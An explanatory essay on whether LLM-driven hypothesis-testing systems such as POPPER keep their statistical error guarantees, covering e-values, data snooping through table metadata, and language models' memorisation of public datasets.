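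HypAgent, the system in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), looks for several hypotheses that together explain variation in an outcome, such as how late people return their library books. Its prompt for proposing new directions contains the schema, 1,000 random rows, the hypotheses already confirmed or rejected, and results from earlier analyses. It also contains a summary of the residual, the part of the outcome that the confirmed hypotheses leave unexplained. If HypAgent had already confirmed that younger borrowers return books later, the residual would be the lateness that remains after accounting for age.

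This helps exploration because it lets the model focus on what is still unexplained. But residuals come from the outcome data, so a summary of them can point the model to chance patterns. The sample of rows can do the same, and for the library's 200 borrowers it would be the entire table. In a table with millions of rows, the sample would have little effect on a test of the whole table, though 1,000 rows would often be enough to show a difference as large as 30% versus 20% late returns. Any of this information is safe to share if the final test uses data that played no part in the exploration. Otherwise, the test's p-value needs a correction for the search.

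*Fisher-R1* (2026) has no information barrier. A single agent receives a scientific question, a dataset and a description of the data, then chooses a statistical method, runs it in R and reports a p-value and a decision. Because the question is part of the task, the agent has less freedom to search for a hypothesis that fits the data. It can still see data summaries, diagnostics and p-values before it settles on a method, so the forking-paths problem remains for the choice of analysis. The evaluation compares the agent's p-value and decision with a hidden answer key, which can reveal a poor choice of method on a benchmark, but a researcher with a new question has no such key.

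## What must be true for its error guarantee to hold?

POPPER validates a hypothesis when its running total of evidence, expressed as e-values, reaches 10. Huang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, this happens at most 10% of the time when the main null hypothesis is true. Hiding the data from the design agent supports only part of one of those assumptions.

### E-values as bets

In *E-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) interpret an e-value as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with $1, and the e-value is the amount they end up with. If the null hypothesis is true, that amount is at most $1 on average, so a large profit is a reason to doubt the null hypothesis.

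Suppose the library pairs up its borrowers and sends a reminder to one randomly chosen member of each pair. In some pairs, exactly one member returns a book late. If reminders do nothing, that person is equally likely to have received the reminder or not. A bettor who thinks reminders work bets half their money, at even odds, that the late borrower didn't get one. Their $1 becomes $1.50 or $0.50, which averages $1 if reminders do nothing. Six wins in a row would turn $1 into $11.39, and the chance of that is 1 in 64 if reminders do nothing.

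If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ending up with $10 or more is at most 10%. If that probability were higher, those cases alone would contribute more than 0.1 × $10 = $1 to the average, which can't exceed $1. The same reasoning shows that the probability of ending up with $c or more is at most 1/c for any amount c, which is Markov's inequality.

E-values are also easier to combine than p-values. Two p-values of 0.3 multiply to 0.09, but two independent tests of true null hypotheses give a product that small about 31% of the time. Fisher's combined test corrects for this, but Huang and colleagues point out that it relies on strong assumptions, such as independent p-values, and doesn't control false positives if the analyst decides after each test whether to run another, as POPPER does.

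### Turning a p-value into an e-value

POPPER's execution agent returns p-values, which the program converts with the formula

e = κ · p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. Many other ways of constructing e-values require a statistical model of the data, which is impractical when an agent can choose almost any test. Jin adds a practical reason: the team found that the language models of early 2025 were good at producing valid p-values but not at producing e-values directly.

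To check that the formula gives an e-value, suppose the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of e is then

∫₀¹ κ · p^(κ−1) dp = 1^κ − 0^κ = 1.

Some valid p-values tend to be larger than this, which does no harm because larger p-values give smaller e-values and so can only lower the average.

With κ = 1/2, which matches POPPER's published totals, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. To reach 10 with a single test, √p has to be at most 0.05, so p has to be at most 0.0025. An ordinary test at the 10% level needs only p ≤ 0.1, so this is a big sacrifice of power if there is only one test. The sacrifice shrinks as tests accumulate:

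| Number of tests | Approximate p-value needed if all the tests give the same one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.10 |

A simpler formula, e = 1/p, would give 10 for a p-value of 0.1, but its average under the null hypothesis is infinite. κ must also be chosen before seeing the p-value. For p = 0.01, the best choice is about 0.22, which gives an e-value of 8 instead of 5. Vovk and Wang warn that always picking the best κ does not give a valid e-value, and the average is again infinite. This is data snooping on a small scale, since the same p-value determines both the bet and its outcome.

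*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) uses another valid conversion, 1/√p − 1, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into 9 but a p-value of 1 into 0. The first test of ZAP70 gave a p-value of 1, so under this formula the bettor would have lost everything and the total would have stayed at 0 whatever the later tests found. With κ = 1/2, a single test can at most halve the total.

### The three assumptions

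H₀ is the main null hypothesis, hᵢ is the null sub-hypothesis in round i, eᵢ is the e-value from that round, and Dᵢ is all the data the system has used by the end of that round.

The implication assumption is that if H₀ is true, then hᵢ is true in every round. In the library's randomised trial, H₀ might be that reminders don't affect borrowers at all, and h₁ that they don't affect the rate of late returns. The second follows from the first. Now suppose the library had let people sign up for reminders, and the agent proposed comparing those who did with those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely to sign up, so the two groups could differ even if reminders do nothing. A perfectly valid test would then correctly reject h₁, and POPPER would wrongly count the result as evidence against H₀. (Huang and colleagues' explanation of this assumption says that the situations hᵢ describes must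 be contained in those H₀ describes. This is backwards, though their formal statement and proof are right.)

The second ZAP70 test, which compared gene activity across tissues, seems to break this assumption. Genes can be active in the same tissues without regulating each other, for instance because those tissues contain a lot of immune cells. So even if ZAP70 doesn't regulate IL-2, the activity of the two genes could still be correlated. Without this test's factor of 5.33, the reported total of 30.78 would have been about 5.8, too low to validate the hypothesis.

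The relevance checker is supposed to enforce this assumption, but it is prompted to rate tests on strength of evidence, mechanistic connection and predictive value. The correlation test could score well on all three. Three members of the team rated 90 proposed tests using the checker's rubric and judged 77% to be strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. So the checker was somewhat lenient even by its own rubric, and these ratings don't show how many of the tests met the implication assumption.

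The sequential information assumption has two parts. The agents' training must be independent of the data, and whenever hᵢ is true,

E[eᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁] ≤ 1,

where E[·] means the expected value and the bar means "given". In betting terms, the next bet has to be fair or worse for the bettor, whatever has happened so far. With POPPER's formula, it is enough that P(pᵢ ≤ t | Dᵢ₋₁) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1.

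This allows the agent to choose its second test based on the result of the first, but not to bet on something it already knows. If a test gives p = 0.02, its e-value is about 3.5. Running the same test again on the same rows gives another 3.5 and raises the total to 12.5, even though there is no new evidence. Each p-value is valid by itself, but the second is completely predictable from the first. With ten copies of one test, the false-positive rate would be about 16%, above the 10% limit. Jin therefore lists "data is not reused" among the conditions.

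If several analyses have to share a dataset, Vovk and Wang suggest averaging their e-values instead of multiplying them. The average is still an e-value however strongly the e-values depend on each other, because if each is at most 1 in expectation, so is their average. Averaging is much stricter than multiplying. The four rounds for ZAP70, counting the failed test as 0.5, average about 7.3, which would not have validated the hypothesis. Averaging also doesn't correct for snooping, so each e-value still has to come from a test chosen without looking at its data.

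The optional stopping assumption is that the decision to stop after round i depends only on Dᵢ. POPPER satisfies this because it stops when the total reaches 10 or when it runs out of rounds. The 10% limit would hold even if the stopping rule broke this assumption, for example by using advance knowledge of later results. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) cites Ville's inequality, which limits the probability that the total ever reaches 10. But *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) points out that if the decision to stop uses outside information, the final total might not be an e-value. It would then be unsafe to multiply it by other e-values or use it in other calculations that require them.

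The error guarantee does not cover a user who reruns POPPER because the first run failed. Restarting resets the total to 1, which erases the first run's losses, and the probability that at least one of the two runs validates a false hypothesis can be as high as 20%.

### The proof

Suppose H₀ is true. Let Tᵢ be the running total after round i, so T₀ = 1 and Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ · eᵢ.

By the implication assumption, hᵢ is true in every round, so the limit on eᵢ always applies. At the start of round i, the system already knows Tᵢ₋₁, which therefore comes out of the expectation:

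E[Tᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁] = Tᵢ₋₁ · E[eᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁] ≤ Tᵢ₋₁.

A sequence like this, which is never expected to rise, is called a supermartingale. If the total is 2.67 after two rounds, its expected value after the third is at most 2.67.

Next, let τ be the round in which POPPER stops, and suppose the total is frozen from then on. In any later round, the frozen total doesn't change. In any round before that, it isn't expected to rise. Because of the optional stopping assumption, the system knows which case it is in before it sees the round's data, so it can't continue only in the rounds that are going to go well. The expected value of the frozen total therefore never exceeds its starting value:

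E[T_τ] ≤ T₀ = 1.

This is a simple case of Doob's optional stopping theorem. The final total is therefore itself an e-value, and Markov's inequality gives

P(T_τ ≥ 1/α) ≤ α · E[T_τ] ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, the probability of reaching 10 is at most 10%.

The proof does not account for the fact that language models choose their outputs partly at random. Strictly, "what the system knows" should include those random choices. The omission makes no difference as long as the choices are independent of the data, which Gunsilius and colleagues assume explicitly in their own model of a coding agent.

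The 10% limit is also loose. If every assumption held and each new p-value were uniformly distributed regardless of earlier results, a false hypothesis would reach the threshold of 10 within three tests about 1.0% of the time and within five tests about 1.8% of the time (with κ = 1/2). A measured false-positive rate near 10% would therefore be within POPPER's limit, but would probably mean that at least one assumption was failing.

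Small violations compound over the rounds. Suppose the execution agent always computes two independent p-values and reports the smaller. The average e-value under the null hypothesis is then 4/3 instead of 1. Over five rounds, the expected combined e-value could be as high as (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2, and the proof would guarantee only that the false-positive rate is at most 42%. The actual rate would be well below that because the original limit was loose, but the guarantee would no longer be useful.

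### What does the schema-only rule contribute?

Huang and colleagues say that the assumptions "are not naturally satisfied by an arbitrary LLM" and that they aimed to satisfy them approximately. The schema-only rule is one of several measures they used:

| Requirement | Does the schema-only rule provide it? | What POPPER relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Each null sub-hypothesis follows from H₀ | No | The design agent's self-check and the relevance checker |
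| The choice of sub-hypothesis doesn't draw on unused data | Yes, unless the metadata reveal something about the results | The schema-only rule |
| The p-value is valid | No | The execution agent's statistical skill and honesty |
| Each round uses fresh data | No | The design agent's choice of tests |
| The agents' training is independent of the data | No | Users picking datasets that are unlikely to be in the training data |
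| The decision to stop ignores future results | No | A fixed rule in the program |

Even for the choice of test, the rule covers only the design agent's decisions. Huang and colleagues write each e-value as eᵢ = fᵢ(newly used data), where fᵢ is the whole procedure that turns those data into a number. Neither hᵢ nor fᵢ may depend on data the system has not yet used. The design agent chooses hᵢ but often leaves part of fᵢ to the execution agent, which can see the rows.

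An honest execution agent can also return an invalid p-value by mistake. In an example from *Fisher-R1*, GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a dataset but used linear regression anyway, which led to a false discovery. The code ran correctly, but the method was wrong for the data, and a barrier around the designer would not have prevented that error.

### What share of validated hypotheses are false?

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee doesn't limit the share of validated hypotheses that are false, because that share also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and POPPER detects 60% of them, the 10% limit allows up to 90 false positives alongside the 60 true ones, so 60% of the validated hypotheses could be false. At the 1.8% rate calculated above, there would be about 16 false positives, or 21% of those validated.

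Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the extreme case they give, every hypothesis is false, so every validated hypothesis is also false, but the Type-I error guarantee still holds.

The usual measure of this problem is the false discovery rate (FDR). Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, defines it as

FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of null hypotheses that the system rejects and V is the number it rejects wrongly. The "max" just makes the fraction 0 when there are no rejections.

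Huang and colleagues suggest two extensions but didn't test either. The stricter one divides α by the number of hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses and α = 0.1, each would need a final e-value of at least 200, and the probability of even one false positive would be at most 10%. The other, eBH, uses the final e-values to control the false discovery rate (FDR). It accepts a group of k hypotheses out of M if each has an e-value of at least M/(kα). To accept 5 out of 20 at an FDR of 10%, each of the five would need at least 40.

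To make good use of eBH, POPPER would have to keep testing promising hypotheses after their totals reach 10, which the optional stopping assumption allows. It currently stops as soon as the total reaches 10, and eBH accepts a hypothesis with a total of exactly 10 only if it accepts every hypothesis on the list. The published totals of 30.78 for ZAP70 and 20.94 for GRAP2 would both fall short of 40.

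A system that generates hypotheses continuously also has to decide on each one before it has the full list. Sargsyan uses a method called LORD, in which each test uses up part of the error limit and each discovery restores some, so the cut-off changes as testing goes on. In an illustration with a target of 5%, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048 but doesn't count as a discovery because its cut-off is about 0.0025. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, a fixed cut-off of 0.05 led to an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept it near 1%. *e-GAI* (2025) describes e-LOND, an e-value method that controls the FDR for a stream of hypotheses even if the e-values depend on each other in unknown ways. That would suit a system that tests many hypotheses on the same database.

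These methods have their own requirements, which overlap with POPPER's. Sargsyan's computer-checked proof for LORD assumes that p-values are uniform when the null hypothesis is true, that each cut-off depends only on past results, and that future p-values are independent of past decisions. If an agent has seen the test data while building what it tests, its p-values will be too small, and Sargsyan notes that no FDR correction can fix that.

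## Can table metadata reveal the results?

An agent can learn something about the test data without seeing the rows, because people often write metadata after collecting and analysing the data. Huang and colleagues also depart from the schema-only rule in POPPER's prompt, where they describe each table "with columns and example rows".

These rows contain real values in the published GRAP2 run. One gives the activity of the gene OR4F5 in fat tissue as 0.0453961. Another records an interaction between two yeast genes, with a score of −5.6431 and the PubMed number of the article that reported it. The design agent also read these rows, and while checking its first proposal, it noted that the example row didn't mention GRAP2 or IL-2 but that the full table should include both.

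Huang and colleagues don't state in the software's documentation what the design agent receives, so users should inspect the prompt before relying on the barrier.

The sample rows leak almost no information in Huang and colleagues' biology experiments. The design agent sees one row from each of 22 tables, which together hold about 85 million records, and a yeast interaction has no obvious bearing on human IL-2. But the package accepts any CSV file, and one row reveals a larger share of a small table.

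Suppose the agent sees one of the library's 200 borrowers, 50 of whom returned a book late. If that borrower got a reminder and was on time, or got none and was late, the agent proposes a one-sided test for reminders reducing lateness. Otherwise, it proposes the opposite test. If reminders do nothing, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 5.6%. With 20 borrowers, 5 of them late, it would be roughly 7%. (Both figures use a normal approximation, which is crude for 20 borrowers.)

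### How results get into metadata

Example rows are easy to remove from a prompt. Column names are a more serious problem because the schema-only rule allows all of them, and some columns exist only because of an earlier finding.

Suppose an analyst tests reminders in 20 subgroups of borrowers, gets the smallest p-value for teenagers at the North branch, and adds a yes/no column called north_teen. The design agent sees the column name and proposes testing reminders in that group. If reminders do nothing and the 20 tests are independent, the proposed test is significant at the 5% level 64% of the time, the same as if the agent had run all 20 tests itself and picked the one with the smallest p-value.

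A column called responder can be even worse. If the analyst marked reminded borrowers as responders when they returned their books on time, a test of whether responders are late less often is circular, and its p-value would be invalid even if the library had fixed the test in advance. A column called days_late_trimmed, which leaves out extreme values, is harder to judge because it would have the same name whether the analyst removed a few recording errors or removed whatever values kept a result from being significant.

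Text descriptions can reveal as much as column names, though not every table has them. The description "days past the due date" is harmless, but adding "lower for reminded borrowers" reveals the direction of the effect, which is enough to double the false-positive rate of a one-sided test. "Exclude the South branch, where reminders often failed to send" is a reasonable instruction if someone wrote it before seeing South's results, but the description alone doesn't show when they wrote it.

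Row counts usually reveal less, but this depends on how the library organises its tables. If it keeps late returns by reminded borrowers in one table and late returns by other borrowers in another, the row counts are 18 and 32, which are the trial's entire result. Counts of missing values can reveal this too if each group has its own column for late fees and the library fills it in only for late returns. The social-science system described earlier gives its hypothesis agent the number of non-empty entries in every column, so the agent would see both numbers.

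Missing values can also be informative when somebody removes data to hide an answer. In a 2008 contest on diagnosing pneumonia from hospital files (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, *Medical Data Mining*), the organisers removed some of the diagnosis codes they had used to define the correct answers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) report in *Breast Cancer Identification* that this partial removal could be detected.

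Lists of categories and value ranges often help a designer, for example by showing whether the branch column contains names or codes. Langroid, a library for building language-model applications, has a function that describes a table to a model by listing up to 10 distinct values from each column. This is harmless for the branch column, but if a column recorded what happened after each reminder and "returned on time" was the only value listed, the list would reveal that no reminded borrower was late.

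### The patient numbers that predicted cancer

Identifiers look meaningless, but their numbering often reflects how somebody assembled the data. The 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, asked entrants to detect breast cancer using measurements from medical images of 1,712 patients. Perlich and colleagues, whose team won, found that the patient ID was a strong predictor:

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
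|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

One task was to list as many patients as possible who definitely did not have cancer, and a single mistake disqualified the entry. On the training data, models without the IDs typically included a patient with cancer within the first 200 or so names. Models with the IDs listed about 1,100 patients before including one with cancer. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

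The association between patient ID and cancer also held in the competition's separate test data, so it was not due to chance, and a significant p-value for it would not have been a false positive. The problem for a system like POPPER would be the implication assumption, because the null sub-hypothesis that ID and cancer are unrelated is false in this population, even though a patient's number has no medical connection to cancer.

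*Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not legitimately be available. That describes the KDD Cup well, but snooping involves a different kind of leakage, in which the designer learns about the chance variation in the test data. Identifiers can cause this kind too. If the library numbers its loans in the order that borrowers return them, the designer can get a hint about which group returned its loans later from the range of numbers in each group.

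Removing the IDs would not have fixed the KDD Cup data. Perlich and colleagues tried to predict the patient's ID group from the 117 measurements, using only the image regions without cancer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.865 for the lowest IDs and 0.75 for the highest. The measurements therefore carried information about where the data came from, and so about how common cancer was there. Perlich and colleagues conclude that all the models in the competition probably looked better than they were.

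They also present the discovery as an argument for exploring data with an open mind, which is a fair objection to hiding data from everybody. A designer who sees only a column called patient_id has no reason to suspect a defect in it. Somebody should still look for such defects, but that person shouldn't also choose the tests or tell the designer which results look promising.

### Which tables are in the database?

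The choice of tables can reveal results before the agent reads any column names. If the library deletes the records of every pilot scheme that fails, a table called text_reminder_pilot suggests that reminders worked. In DiscoveryBench, each dataset accompanies a published hypothesis, so a dataset's presence is some evidence that somebody found something in it.

The presence of a table is usually the weakest way for metadata to reveal results, because it doesn't show which outcome or subgroup looks best. It is also one of the hardest to correct, because the data were selected before anyone wrote the schema.

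Some tables consist largely of selected results. The GWAS Catalog contains only associations that studies have reported, so finding some near a gene is not surprising. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the execution agent tested whether the region around the gene MAK16 had unusually many associations with immune traits by comparing it with 500 randomly chosen regions of the same length. This is much better than only counting the associations near MAK16, because the counts for the random regions come from the same selective catalogue.

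### How much can a few bits of metadata do?

Suppose the metadata could have taken at most 2^k different forms, depending on the data. This is the number of possibilities that k bits can distinguish. Hold everything else about the design agent fixed, including any random choices it makes independently of the data. Each form of the metadata then leads to one test, so the agent can reach at most 2^k tests. It can produce a false positive only if at least one of them is significant. If every null hypothesis is true and each test is valid when fixed in advance, the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

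P(false positive) ≤ P(p₁ ≤ α) + P(p₂ ≤ α) + … ≤ 2^k · α.

For k = 3, suppose the analyst tests eight subgroups instead of 20 and adds a column named after the one with the smallest p-value. There are eight possible names, so the false-positive rate is at most 8 × 0.05, or 40%. If the tests are independent, the actual rate is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The library could bring the limit back to 5% by requiring a p-value of at most 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625.

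If the metadata reveals one bit about the results, the false positive rate of a test at the 5% level can rise to at most 10%. An agent that learns the direction of the observed effect and picks the matching one-sided test reaches exactly 10%, because the two one-sided tests can't both be significant on the same data.

A similar argument applies to POPPER's running total of e-values. Each of the 2^k possible forms of the metadata corresponds to a hypothetical version of POPPER whose design agent always sees that form, whatever the data. If the other assumptions hold, each version's final total is an e-value. The real total equals one of these totals, so it can't exceed their sum, and its expected value is at most 2^k. Three bits would therefore raise the guaranteed limit from 10% to 80%. To restore the 10% limit, POPPER would need a threshold of 80 instead of 10, and the ZAP70 total of 30.78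 would not reach it.

The actual rate would be much lower than 80% because the original limit was loose. For five tests, three bits of metadata could raise the ideal-case rate from 1.8% to at most about 14%. If the agent gets the same metadata in every round, those bits count only once for the whole run. P-values and error messages returned between rounds are separate sources of information.

Counting the forms the metadata could take soon stops giving a useful limit on the chance of a false positive. Five bits allow 32 forms, so at the 5% level the limit is 160%, which rules out nothing. The age range in the loans table could be any of about 5,000 pairs of ages, which is more than 12 bits, yet knowing that borrowers are between 15 and 71 doesn't help predict whether late borrowers got reminders.

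### Measuring the information more precisely

Max-information, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduces, takes account of how strongly the metadata depend on the data. If D is the dataset and M is the metadata, it is

I∞(D; M) = log₂ max [ P(D = d, M = m) / (P(D = d) · P(M = m)) ],

where the maximum is over all possible datasets d and metadata m. The denominator is the probability of the same combination if the metadata had come from a separate, unrelated dataset. If the max-information is k bits, no combination is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be in that case.

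The same factor applies to any set of combinations, including the set that produces a false positive. With metadata from an unrelated dataset, the false-positive rate is at most α, as in the one-test argument. With the real metadata, it is therefore at most 2^k · α. This is the same formula as before, but k no longer has to be a whole number, and k is zero if the metadata don't depend on the data.

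Suppose a careless clerk records the direction of the effect correctly only 60% of the time. There are still two possible notes, so counting them gives a limit of 10% on the false-positive rate. But a "lower" note is only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times as likely when late returns really were lower as it is overall, so the max-information is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits. This gives a tighter limit of 1.2 × 5% = 6%, which is the actual rate for an agent that follows the note.

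An approximate version ignores combinations with a small total probability β and adds β to the limit, which becomes 2^k · α + β. This can lower the limit considerably, as it does for the example row from the 200 borrowers. If all 50 late borrowers were in the reminder group, a row showing a late, reminded borrower would be twice as likely as usual, so the max-information is one bit and the limit is 10%. But that split is almost impossible if reminders do nothing. The reminder group has 25 late borrowers on average, and the probability of a count at least 12 away from that is roughly 0.02%. Ignoring those cases gives a limit of about 7.2%, closer to the 5.6% calculated earlier.

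*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) uses mutual information instead, which is an average over all the possible combinations, while max-information looks at the worst one. It measures how much the choice of which estimate to report, T, depends on the values that the estimates happen to take, φ. The result is a limit on bias:

|average of (reported estimate − true value)| ≤ σ · √(2 · I(T; φ)).

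Here σ is the size of the random error in each estimate, and I(T; φ) is in units of natural logarithms. The errors must be roughly normal or have thinner tails. If the analyst's column name identifies the largest of eight independent estimates, the mutual information is ln 8, or 2.08, and the limit on the bias is about 2.0σ. The actual bias for normal errors is about 1.4σ, so reminders that do nothing would appear to help the chosen subgroup by 1.4 standard errors on average.

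Mutual information is less suitable for p-values because it is an average, which can hide the unusual datasets that produce false positives. Suppose the library uses a strict cut-off of 0.001, and the analyst describes a subgroup in the metadata only if its p-value is below that. With 20 independent subgroups and no real effects, a description appears in about 2% of datasets. The mutual information is less than a quarter of a bit, but an agent that tests whichever subgroup is described has a false-positive rate of about 2%, 20 times the intended 0.1%. Max-information would be about 10 bits here, which reflects the risk much better.

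### Why does some information do no harm?

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* distinguishes good information, which data analysis is supposed to extract, from "bad information" about the noise in the estimates. For a p-value, the relevant noise is the chance variation that determines whether the test is significant when the null hypothesis is true. In the one-test argument, where S is the chosen test, the false-positive rate stays at or below α if P(p_s ≤ α | S = s) equals P(p_s ≤ α), meaning that a test is no more or less likely to be significant given that it was chosen. S can depend on other features of the data without breaking this equality.

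In the library's trial, the chance variation comes from the random assignment of reminders. If reminders do nothing, the same 50 borrowers would have been late whoever received them. The library could therefore show the designer every borrower's age, branch and days late, and the shuffling test would still be valid as long as the designer couldn't see the reminder column or anything computed from it. Those thousands of bits would be harmless, but revealing the direction of the difference between the two groups, which is a single bit, can double the false-positive rate.

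Whether information is safe to show depends on the test. The age and lateness columns together are safe to show before a test of reminders, but not before a test of whether younger borrowers return books later. The range of a single column can be enough to reveal the result of a test of that column's average. Many existing databases also have no random assignment, so it is harder to tell which features of the data are unrelated to a test's result. POPPER's design agent can choose among many kinds of test, so a safe schema must not reveal the results of any of them.

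### Writing a safe schema

The safest schema is one that somebody writes before collecting the data, because it can't depend on values that don't exist yet. For existing data, the library can often generate one from the collection protocol, the document that says what staff planned to record and how:

| Item | Generated from the data | Generated from the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Everything in the analyst's working file, including north_teen | The fields the library planned to record |
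| Borrower age | 15 to 71 | A whole number from 0 to 120 |
| Branch | The branches that occur in the table | All five branches |
| Number of rows | The current count in each table | 200 borrowers, 100 in each group |
| Example row | A real borrower | An invented borrower in the same format |

Invented example rows provide most of the benefit of real ones, since the designer mainly needs to see how the table records its values. Random codes can replace sequential identifiers, but they won't remove differences between data sources, like those in the KDD Cup data.

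If a program generates the metadata, the library can check it by shuffling the reminder column and running the program again. Anything that changes depends on who received a reminder, so the designer shouldn't see it. This would catch the row counts of 18 and 32, but not a column name or description that a person chose after seeing the results. For those, the library needs a record of who added each one, when, and whether they had already seen the outcomes.

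These rules can lead a designer to propose tests that the data can't support. For example, a designer who knows only that ages can run from 0 to 120 may propose a test among borrowers over 80 when the table has none. POPPER can request another proposal when a test fails, so the main loss is time and some statistical power. The execution agent can also check whether the table has enough suitable rows, as long as it reports only whether the test is possible.

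A clean schema may be hard to write for a heavily used public database because researchers have been adding columns and descriptions for years. In that case, the original data dictionary is a better starting point than the current tables. But even a clean schema may prompt a language model to recall a dataset from its training data.

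## What if the language model has already seen the data?

Hiding the rows from a design agent does little to prevent data snooping if its model learned the results in training. Huang and colleagues' error guarantee for POPPER assumes that the agents' training is independent of all the data the system could use, including tables it hasn't opened yet.

That is easy to believe of a private table like the library's loans, but doubtful for the databases in their demonstrations. The GWAS Catalog compiles associations from published studies, so its contents also appear in the scientific literature. GTEx's first main results came out in 2015, and papers and reference websites have since repeated many of its figures for individual genes. For DiscoveryBench's published hypotheses, a model may have read the paper that gives the answer. Outsiders usually can't check, because the companies that build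 the leading models don't publish their training data.

### Three ways to know about a dataset

A design agent might expect reminders to work on teenagers for any of these reasons:

| What the model learned from | What it knows | Is the choice of test still independent of the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials at other libraries | Teenagers tend to respond to text messages | Yes, this is ordinary expertise |
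| A paper that analysed this trial | Teenagers responded in this trial | No, the result is already known |
| The rows of this trial | Who got a reminder and who was late | No, the model could work out the result of any test |

We can tell these apart by asking whether the model's information would be the same if the library had happened to assign the reminders to different borrowers. The results of the trials elsewhere would not have changed, but the paper and the rows would have, so a model that draws on either is using the chance variation in the test data.

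The distinction is harder to apply to biology. Immunologists know from laboratory experiments that ZAP70 relays signals inside T cells, which then produce IL-2. A model that proposes comparing the two genes in GTEx for this reason is using expertise. If it proposes the comparison because a website listed the tissues where GTEx found each gene active, it knows roughly how the test will come out. But much of what biologists now believe about gene activity comes partly from GTEx, so a textbook can pass on GTEx's results without naming it. This does little harm when other datasets show the same pattern, because the pattern is then unlikely to be due to chance.

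### A published result that comes back

Suppose the library put its trial data online, and a paper reported that reminders reduced lateness among teenagers (p = 0.01). The researchers had tried 20 subgroups and reported the best one. A design agent whose model was trained on the paper sees the columns borrower_age and reminder, and proposes a test among teenagers. The execution agent runs it on the same rows and gets 0.01 again. POPPER converts this to an e-value of 5, half the threshold of 10. Someone inspecting the prompts would find nothing wrong, since they showed the design agent only the schema.

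If reminders have no effect and the 20 tests are independent, the smallest p-value is 0.01 or less in about 18% of datasets, instead of 1%. The average e-value from the best of 20 tests is about 4, but the guarantee holds only if it is at most 1. If POPPER picked the best of 20 tests in each of two rounds, using a different published dataset each time, it would validate a false hypothesis about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for two properly chosen tests.

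An agent's false-positive rate can rise even if the paper it has seen involved no data snooping. Suppose the researchers planned a single test, but journals publish only significant results. The agent repeats the published test if there is one, and otherwise picks a different test. The false-positive rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%, the same as for picking the smaller of two p-values. The rate is 5% only if the agent would have proposed the same test whatever the paper found. Even then, the p-value adds no information for a reader who has already seen the paper.

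Benchmarks that shuffle the data to create true null hypotheses can't detect this leak, because shuffling destroys the results that the model remembers.

### How well do models remember tables?

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce tables word for word. The models had to continue a file from its opening rows, give the next row from a random place in the file, fill in a distinctive value missing from a row, or give only the first token (a word or part of one) of the next row. Both models could continue the opening rows of all six popular datasets that were freely available before 2021. For four of the six, including a list of Titanic passengers, the researchers also found evidence that the models had memorised rows from throughout the file. The researchers found no such evidence for five newer or restricted datasets.

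Memorisation also made the models look better at prediction. When Bordt and colleagues slightly changed the numbers and reformatted the tables, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised datasets but didn't fall on the others.

Word-for-word tests can miss a lot of contamination. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used multiple-choice questions instead. They hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to pick the true values from five options. On Adult, a well-known table of US census records, the earlier tests had found nothing in any model tested (0 correct rows out of 250). With multiple choice, all six models in the final comparison did significantly better than guessing. Four of the eight public datasets showed contamination in most of the models.

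This standard is too lenient to prove that a model remembers rows. Adult has columns for both sex and family relationship, so a model can do better than guessing by knowing that husbands are men. On the Titanic data, accuracy stayed fairly high even after Silvestri and colleagues shuffled each column separately, which left no real passengers to remember. Some of the advantage therefore came from knowing which values are common. The negative results are also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a dataset. The models showed no sign of knowing an old, public mushroom dataset, and Silvestri and colleagues say their method can't prove that a model never saw a dataset.

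Searching the training data gives a more definite answer when the data are open. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, did this for Tabula-8B, whose developers had released its training tables. The model scored 99.6% on a test dataset about women's employment in the US. All 753 rows were in the training data, with the correct answers, under slightly different column names (k618 instead of kids618, for example). Another test asked for the day of the week of exercise sessions. None of the sessions they looked for were in the training data, but 844 records in unrelated tables gave the weekday for one of the test dates. A search for copied rows would not have found these records. Gorla and Puduppully searched only for the datasets on which the model did best, so their results don't show how common the problem is.

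### Can column names alone trigger recall?

None of these studies tested this directly. Bordt and colleagues' "header test" shows the model several opening rows as well as the column names. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports a test in the opposite direction, in which GPT-4o correctly named the columns of a public heart-disease dataset from a few of its rows. POPPER's design agent gets the column names and one example row, less than the header test provides.

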